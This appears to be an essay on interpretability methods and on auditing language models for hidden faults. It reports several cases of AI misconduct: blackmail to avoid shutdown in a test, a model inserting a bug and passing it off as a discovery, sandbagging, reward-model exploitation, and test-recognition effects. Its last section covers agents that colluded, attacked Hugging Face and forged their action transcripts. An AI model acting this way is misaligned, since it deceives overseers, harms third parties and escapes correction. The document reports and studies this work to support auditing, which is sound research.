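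Nobody can yet produce anything like the chess log for a large language model in ordinary use. Researchers can train a probe only where they know which propositions are true, and this is easy to establish in Othello but hard elsewhere. A standard probe covers one proposition that somebody chose in advance, and it is not obvious how to build one for goals. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable substitute for such a log because it often misstates the reasons for an answer and probably leaves out a good deal.

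It can also be unclear how to correct a log. Suppose a log records that a shopping agent wants to buy the best product, but the agent nearly always buys the first one it saw. One could delete the goal, or keep it and add a judgement that the first product is the best. Chalmers thinks that wanting something partly means acting in ways one believes will bring it about. This would rule out a goal that never affected what the agent did, but either correction fits the purchases. Internal evidence might decide between them. Researchers would have a reason to keep the goal if they found an internal state containing quality ratings for the products, with the first rated higher, and if editing that state changed the purchase.

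Chalmers, like Williams and colleagues, is an explanatory pluralist. He says that explanations in terms of algorithms will often predict better than explanations in terms of attitudes, but that attitudes give reasons people can follow. If we would predict checkmate from the second chess player's log, but from its algorithm that it would take the pawn, we should expect it to take the pawn, and we should then correct the log. On Chalmers's principles, whether a log entry is correct depends partly on the computation, so he can say more about such conflicts than pluralism alone does. He admits, though, that nobody has a complete theory of which facts give a system a particular belief or goal.

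Until somebody does, a log could be easy to read and still be wrong. Chalmers gives the example of a model that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group. If its log listed those refusals as a goal, a bank using the model might spend months trying to remove a goal the model never had.

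## Whether outputs or internals single out one explanation

An account of a model's algorithm can be easy to read but still wrong. The risk is greatest when several accounts fit everything researchers have observed, just as a negotiator could have won the same discount by listening or by threatening. To see how far outputs and internals narrow the choice, researchers have studied networks small enough for the rival accounts to be written out in full.

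### Adding hours on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition that wraps around, as it does on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their networks worked with 59 numbers rather than 12.

They describe two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each hour spans 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°, measured clockwise from 12 o'clock. With w = 30°, the network represents the number a by the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), which measure how far the point lies towards 12 o'clock and towards 3 o'clock.

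The Clock algorithm adds the angles. For example, 270° + 150° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. A network that represents angles as coordinates has to multiply those coordinates to add the angles, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention makes this multiplication possible. Researchers had already reported this algorithm in a transformer trained on such sums, so it was the natural guess for similar networks.

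The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For 9 + 5, the first factor is cos 60°, or one half, and the angle in the brackets is 210°, so the average lies halfway from the centre to the rim, towards 7 o'clock. For 1 + 1, both points are at 1 o'clock, so their average is there too. The two averages point in opposite directions, even though both sums come to 2 on the clock.

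This happens because averaging halves the sum. Half of 9 + 5 is 7, and half of 1 + 1 is 1. On a clock, 14 and 2 are the same hour because they are a full turn apart, but their halves are only half a turn apart. The average of any pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line from 1 o'clock through the centre to 7 o'clock. For pairs that add up to 3, the line is 15° further round, and so on. These lines divide the clock face like a pizza, and the algorithm outputs the answer whose line is nearest to the average.

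It must also treat the two ends of a line alike. It can do so with absolute values, because half a turn changes only the signs of cos t and sin t, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The average for 9 + 5 has coordinates (−0.43, −0.25), and the average for 1 + 1 has coordinates (0.87, 0.50). Subtracting the second absolute value from the first gives 0.18 for 9 + 5 and 0.37 for 1 + 1. With the axes turned by 45°, the same calculation gives 0.35 and 0.71. The resulting points, (0.18, 0.35) and (0.37, 0.71), both lie at about 63°, where the nearest hour is 2.

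Each network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. The two algorithms produce these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), approximately.

Both formulas give their highest score when c is the correct sum, because a cosine is largest at an angle of zero. The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends only on how far apart the two inputs are. It shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, so their order stays the same unless the factor is zero.

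| Sum | Distance between inputs | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 hours | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 hours | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza algorithm's weak point. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. On a single 12-hour clock, wrong answers to such sums would reveal the algorithm. With 59 numbers, however, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. Networks of both kinds answered correctly for all 3,481 pairs of inputs, so the answers alone could not show which kind a network was.

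She could tell if she saw the scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs that were equally far apart, compared with all pairs. A result near 0 means that distance accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts, and a result near 1 means that it accounts for very little. They got 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other. This measurement is purely behavioural if the scores count as outputs, as Barez and colleagues' definition of a language model's output would suggest.

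They then examined the internals to confirm this. When they removed all but one circle from the first network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but still fits fairly well because the two formulas share a factor. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it.

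The training sums did not determine which algorithm a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those whose attention the researchers had fixed at a constant tended to learn the Pizza. Between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and the switch also depended on the network's width. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

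### One algorithm or two

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two published networks, grouped all the neurons that responded to the same circle, and studied each group's activations together. If a network adds angles, every pair of inputs should land on the rim of a circle, whereas if it takes averages, the pairs should fill the disc inside. They found a disc in both networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, and they say that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

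They support this with a theorem. If the neurons in a group respond to the two inputs in certain simple, symmetrical ways, their activations must form either a disc or the surface of a doughnut, not the Clock's circle. The networks they trained met these conditions almost without exception.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both kinds of network as using the same method, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided both by 3 and by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a different set of possible sums, and the correct answer is the one that the groups jointly support.

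The two networks still differ. If a network used only the average of its inputs, the same tiny change to either input's coordinates would affect its scores in the same way. Zhong and colleagues had compared these effects on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The Pizza network scored 0.99, but the supposed Clock network scored only 0.33, so its scores must depend on something besides the plain average. Whether we call this a second algorithm or a variant of the first depends on how much detail we want, as it does for Williams and colleagues' pluralists. But if the disc is really there, it is wrong to say that the second network adds the angles. The behavioural measurement had detected a real difference, but it could not establish that the Clock algorithm was the cause.

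### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same problem arises when a commercial language model does ordinary addition. In work published on Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95, as it would by any correct method. A person would probably add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The researchers' graph shows two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for last digits of 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this last-digit step to a lookup table, because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

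When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, including carrying the 1. They traced the graph again with this question included and found the same features as before. They propose that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add using whatever steps made its answers more accurate. This training doesn't require the explanation to match the steps. Chater and Myers had warned that a model's account of its reasoning might have little to do with its computation, and the graph lets researchers compare the two directly.

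The researchers also tested the last-digit step on a prompt that didn't look like a sum. Claude had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It correctly predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and its features for adding 6 and 9 were active here too. When the researchers replaced them with the features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

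This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit step and reuses it for different kinds of problem. It is weaker evidence against carrying, because someone who carries also has to add 6 and 9. The main evidence against carrying is the approximate path, which is in the graph but is not part of the school method.

### Many explanations of one network

Looking inside Claude helped because its output and its own explanation both fitted a method it didn't seem to use. But internals can also fit more than one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three units and a single output to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every part. They tried two common strategies for finding a mechanism.

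One strategy starts with the network. The researchers looked for circuits, here meaning subsets of the units and connections that still computed XOR perfectly when they deleted everything else, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, but often more than one gate fit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. If we count 0.5 as "on", the unit computes whether at least one input is on. If we count it as "off", the unit computes whether both are. Either reading is acceptable if the other units can be read consistently with it. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

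The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. To test a proposed place, the researchers replaced its activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of test when they swapped Texas for California. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches to the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

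Larger networks had more valid explanations. When the researchers increased the number of units in each layer from two to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation with the first strategy, and under 2% had exactly one match with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A much bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

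These accounts conflict more seriously than the coarse and fine breakdowns that pluralists accept. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to be explained and the kind of explanation, but the accounts still differed on which algorithm the network used or where in the network that algorithm ran.

The count of circuits overstates the problem, though. If any three of five people could carry a piano, ten different groups of three could do it, but when all five carry it, there is no doubt about who carried it. Similarly, a circuit that works with the rest of the network removed may not be what the complete network relies on. This argument does not apply to the 159 matches, because the researchers tested those in the complete network.

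Méloux and colleagues offer several replies to this problem. One is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if each candidate predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Researchers who want a unique explanation could set stricter criteria, such as evidence that whatever the explanation leaves out makes no difference. Choosing the simplest candidate did not work in these experiments, because several were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also accept that the problem may be less severe in language models, but think that anyone who claims this should show why.

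Several studies from 2026 have examined whether a language model's internals single out one explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a task has several faithful circuits that share few connections. Its reasoning is that a large network contains so many possible subsets of connections that different ones inevitably produce nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small remaining difference does not change the output.

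Two circuits with different parts might still do the same job, like two copies of a program in different places in a computer's memory. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but computed identical functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices an analyst has to make and found circuits that were not interchangeable in this way. So researchers have to test whether different circuits amount to one mechanism.

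Ambiguity also seems to depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might present as the cause of an answer and tested every subset of each group, in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging for explaining confident answers, but people may most want an explanation when a model is unsure.

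Other results suggest that circuits sometimes differ because researchers treat different tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as the same kind of sentence with three people in it instead of two. A circuit found for one variant worked for the other in fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested. Where it didn't, the model may well have used different mechanisms for the two variants, in which case neither circuit was wrong.

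The explanation a researcher finds also depends on the size of the components she studies. In five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, were consistent across examples of a task but much the same for unrelated tasks, so they reveal little about any particular task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example, so an explanation based on one example may not hold for others.

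### Meaning in untrained networks

A method can also produce an explanation where there is nothing of the kind to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, in which parts of the brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some came out positive by chance.

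*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activations that correlated with whether a sentence was favourable. Some passed the usual 5% significance test. That test produces a false positive about once in 20 tries, so a researcher who checks 200 activations should expect about ten of them, most of which standard corrections would remove.

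A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the verdicts better than chance, because even a random network turns "excellent" and "dreadful" into different numbers, which a probe can learn to tell apart. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the verdict, but not that the random network has learned to judge films.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to recognise which words activated it. For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well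 for the random copies as for the original.

For comparison, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models with new random starting numbers for each word every time it occurred. The descriptions then did hardly better than chance. This suggests that a random network can look meaningful because it gives a word such as "river" the same starting numbers each time. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to "river", and the description "the word river" will be correct.

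Heap and colleagues point out that the autoencoders may have described the random networks accurately, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Other measurements did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as more abstract features would, while in the random copies they still responded to only one word or a few. The descriptions also distinguished the two better in the smaller models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games. So a good score for descriptions is poor evidence that a feature came from training, but a trained model's features can still be more than artefacts.

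Interventions are better evidence, but more than one explanation can still fit their results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which searches for circuits, and for places that match an algorithm, succeeded even in random networks. A researcher with enough freedom to choose which activations represent which step can make many algorithms fit. Lindsey and colleagues had less freedom in the Dallas experiment, because the California features came from another prompt. A rival explanation of the model's answer would also have to predict that inserting those features produces "Sacramento".

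*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers also run each method on a randomised copy of the network and report how much better it does on the trained one. This is easy with a network, but neuroscientists cannot randomise a brain. The comparison doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that both do better on the trained network than on the random copy. If many probes fit the same data, researchers can limit the complexity of the probes, and if the network has several routes to the same answer, they need more targeted interventions.

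### A chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on a system people already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and used a simulation that recorded the state of all 3,510 of its transistors. They studied three behaviours: starting up the early video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

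Researchers disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games the chip was running in the tests. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others. Engineers know that the transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding binary digits, and that the instructions the chip reads from memory determine which game it runs. Without comparable knowledge of a brain, someone who saw a similar result there might conclude that a neuron was specific to Donkey Kong.

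Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical method for inferring which regions of the chip influence others found some real connections but missed one that certainly exists. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. These matches were correct, but they don't explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, which is what engineering students learn.

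More data would not have helped, because the researchers already had a complete record of the chip's internals while it ran. Someone who has recorded every activation of a language model is in a similar position.

Jonas and Kording caution that a brain is not a processor and that even starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If the chip had repeated a single operation, disabling transistors might have been more informative. They also think that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs and outputs of one part of the chip might be able to find an adder. Interpretability researchers can often do something like this, because they can choose a prompt that contains only one sum and set any activation to any value. But researchers who look for a particular mechanism may wrongly think they have found it. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, this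 happened with the Clock algorithm.

Jonas and Kording also mention a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is describing it accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part. The hand-set version of InceptionV1's curve detectors nearly meets this standard. Swapping a feature in Claude is a weaker test because it checks one step on one prompt. A hand-built replacement for the model's addition would have to work on sums that nobody had traced.

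## Which kind of study finds hidden faults

Jonas and Kording could judge methods from neuroscience by trying them on a chip that engineers already understood. Researchers can judge methods of finding faults in language models in much the same way. They train a model to have a fault, keep the fault secret from an investigator, and see whether the investigator finds it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organised such a contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chat assistants using a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and to exploit those biases without telling the user. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench*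 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found this hidden objective.

People can find a hidden objective, but four results are too few to show which kind of study led them to it. Teams differ in skill as well as in access to the model. A team that also has the training data might find the objective by reading the data, which would tell us little about the value of studying either the model's internals or its behaviour. The contest is also hard to repeat, since the same people can't take part again once they know the answer.

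### An automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a program that they can run from scratch as often as they like. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user in most conversations, while others misbehave only in certain situations: one favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

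The researchers trained half of the models on conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had displayed it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to keep it secret. Half of each group learned only from examples of answers that kept the behaviour secret. The rest also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, and became more secretive.

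The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each tool had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 trials in total.

Several of the tools only query the model, but in unusual ways. One, called prefilling, writes the first words of the model's reply and has the model continue from there. Another makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A third gives it plain text to continue, with no conversation. The researchers also made "scaffolded" versions of these three tools, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, steering vectors, and activation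 oracles, work on the model's internals. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.

| What the investigator had besides chat | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

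The three scaffolded tools did better than every tool that used internals. On the models that were easiest to investigate, which had learned from documents and had weaker secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger secrecy training, these tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

The query tools seem to have done better because of the large number of varied prompts. Without the helper model, the same three tools succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of trials, no better than chat alone. Most of the internal tools read the model's activations on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A model that favours Russia only in discussions of policy may have nothing unusual in its activations on those prompts. Reading activations on the varied prompts would be a fairer test of whether asking questions works better than looking inside.

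Different tools also found different faults. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. But no internal tool helped it catch the models that favour Anthropic researchers. When it made those models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

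Sometimes a tool found good evidence and the investigator didn't make good use of it. One model writes the expected test answers into its code when it can't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The same happened with Petri, an automated tester that doesn't use a model's internals. Petri described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. The percentages therefore partly measure the ability of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable one.

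### From planted faults to natural ones

The faults that worry developers most would arise by accident in training, which may make them harder or easier to find than faults planted on purpose.

The best tool in AuditBench, which has the model continue plain text, owes much of its success to how the researchers planted the behaviours. It revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of trials on the models that had learned from documents, probably because those models could be made to produce more documents of the same kind. A fault that arose by accident would usually not come from such documents. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

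Planting a fault may also make it unusually easy to find by looking inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training could be much more spread out.

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator was told to identify it. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. This matters because in the trials with honesty steering, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those instead. An auditor who made ten guesses about a harmless model would be wrong every time, but AuditBench does not count that kind of error.

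We therefore learn more from failures in these experiments than from successes. If a tool misses a fault that researchers know is there, then its finding no such fault in another model is poor evidence that the model has none. A success shows only that the tool can find faults planted in that way.

The type of fault matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another contest, in which access to models' answers alone was not enough to identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than they could. This isn't surprising, because a model that hides an ability can give exactly the same answers as one that lacks it.

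### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which can mislead its testers even if it hides none of its abilities.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests it takes. Let a be how often it misbehaves in those tests, and b how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

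If a is zero, b is 10% and the model recognises half of its tests, its measured rate is 5%. If a later version recognises 95% of them and is otherwise unchanged, its measured rate falls to 0.5%. It looks ten times safer, although b is still 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the misleading figure more precise.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures.

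The best evidence that studies of mechanism can help find hidden faults comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined the model with a technique called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

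Let h be the activations at some layer and position, and let h_final be the last layer's activations at that position or a later one. The derivative ∂h_final/∂h gives the effect of a tiny change in h on h_final. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, which then stands in for all the layers above h:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of tokens.

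Averaging over many prompts keeps the list from depending too much on any one prompt. When the question is about the capital of the state containing Dallas, strengthening the activations for Texas makes "Austin" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, the same change should more often make the model mention Texas. The lens should therefore list "Texas", the intermediate idea, even if the model never writes it.

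The researchers applied the lens to a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. Before Claude had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" as Claude read about the affair and "survival" as Claude read about the shutdown. But early in the prompt, the lens also listed "fake" and "fictional".

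To find out whether this recognition affected what Claude did, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from its activations. The share of trials in which Claude stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials (7%), up from none. This is close to the 8% that Anthropic's researchers had found with a steering vector.

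In most of the altered trials, Claude still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Its good behaviour therefore didn't depend only on recognising the test, but the original result of zero overstated how reliable that behaviour was.

The 7% figure has the same weakness as the 8% figure, because removing these directions may do more than hide the signs of a test. In other cases, Gurnee and colleagues take "fake" as a sign that Claude is making something up. If Claude uses the same direction to recognise its own dishonesty, removing it might make Claude more willing to be dishonest. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions would show whether general damage could cause the blackmail, but it would not rule out this more specific effect.

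### What internal readings add to a model's words

In another test, an automated auditor let Claude Opus 4.5 search for anything it was curious about. Claude looked up recent research on interpretability, and the auditor returned made-up results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and instead reported progress in the field that was also made up. While Claude was reading the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude took them for an attempt to manipulate it. The conversation alone does not show this, and a reader might think that Claude had overlooked the results or was protecting Anthropic.

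The lens also helps to tell a deliberate fault from a mistake. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code and failed, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "fake" as Claude wrote that it would "add" something, before its text mentioned deception. Comparing the code before and after could have revealed the inserted bug without the lens, but the lens provides evidence that Claude represented the bug as fake while inserting it.

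In these examples the researchers already knew that something had gone wrong. They also tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models, giving the model harmless prompts such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even on prompts unrelated to its hidden objective. In a version of the model without that objective, neither word appeared in the top 25.

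This is an impressive result, because a question about multiplication would not lead the model to reveal such an objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count, and checking a suspicion against internal evidence is easier than forming the right suspicion from it. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen those two words in a long list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", at each of many layers, and might not have thought them important. AuditBench's investigator had the same difficulty with the features for programming contests.

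In a similar experiment, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned from documents to cheat on programming tests and had then practised doing so. When someone asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "trick". The researchers describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. However, many of these words already appeared before the model had practised any cheating, when it had only read the documents. They may show that the model associates its own coding with the deception it read about, without showing that it planned to deceive this user. Either fault would be worth an auditor's attention.

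There is better evidence that Claude uses what the lens finds. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on questions needing two steps of reasoning fell, nearly to zero with the heaviest removal. Claude could still classify text and pick out facts from a passage. The researchers compare these representations to the "global workspace" described by a neuroscience theory, in which many parts of the brain share a small amount of information. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, in which a separate author tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle that question.

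The lens cannot show that a model has no hidden fault. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the representations it reads account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Other computation happens outside these representations, and Gurnee and colleagues say that a well-practised bad behaviour might too.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Investigators often read this reasoning first, and it is easier to read than activations. It counts as behaviour here because an observer can see it without examining the model's internals, but people read it for what it may reveal about the steps inside.

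Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason for caution, since it described a method that it didn't seem to use. But Claude gave that explanation after answering. Reasoning written beforehand can be part of how a model reaches its answer, because the model reads its own words as it continues. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this. Removing the lens directions damaged Claude's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They interpret this as Claude writing down what it would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

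Written reasoning can still leave out things that matter. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they made its reply begin by choosing the other option. In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for that option. Someone reading the argument would have seen no sign of conflict, but the lens listed "BUT" just after the forced choice far more often than when the reply began with the preferred option.

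### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how much one can learn from records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

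METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. The three relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

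METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, and many agents were already confident that theirs was one of these. These agents had also worked out how to produce the piece of data that counted as a correct answer, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not obtained as intended.

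They were wrong. OpenAI had not included such a check, and the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the answer. An observer who took Dennett's intentional stance and assumed that the agents knew how the test worked could not have explained the attack. Seeing only the searches through Hugging Face's private data, an observer could not have told whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scoring. The agents' reasoning and messages contained the false belief that explained their actions.

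According to METR, the agents' reasoning also contained evidence that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

### What the records left open

Several agents developed a way to tamper with the transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

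The agents showed no similar interest in falsifying their reasoning, and often wrote plainly about their plans to deceive the scoring program. In this respect their reasoning was better evidence than the record of their actions. METR is not sure why the agents were so open, but suggests that they may have learned not to worry about anyone reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, other developers can't assume that their models will be equally open.

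The transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were also far too much for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent had described a malicious code change in innocent-sounding terms, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out.

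To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. That is probably enough to show the main events, but a missing transcript could still contain an unusual fault.

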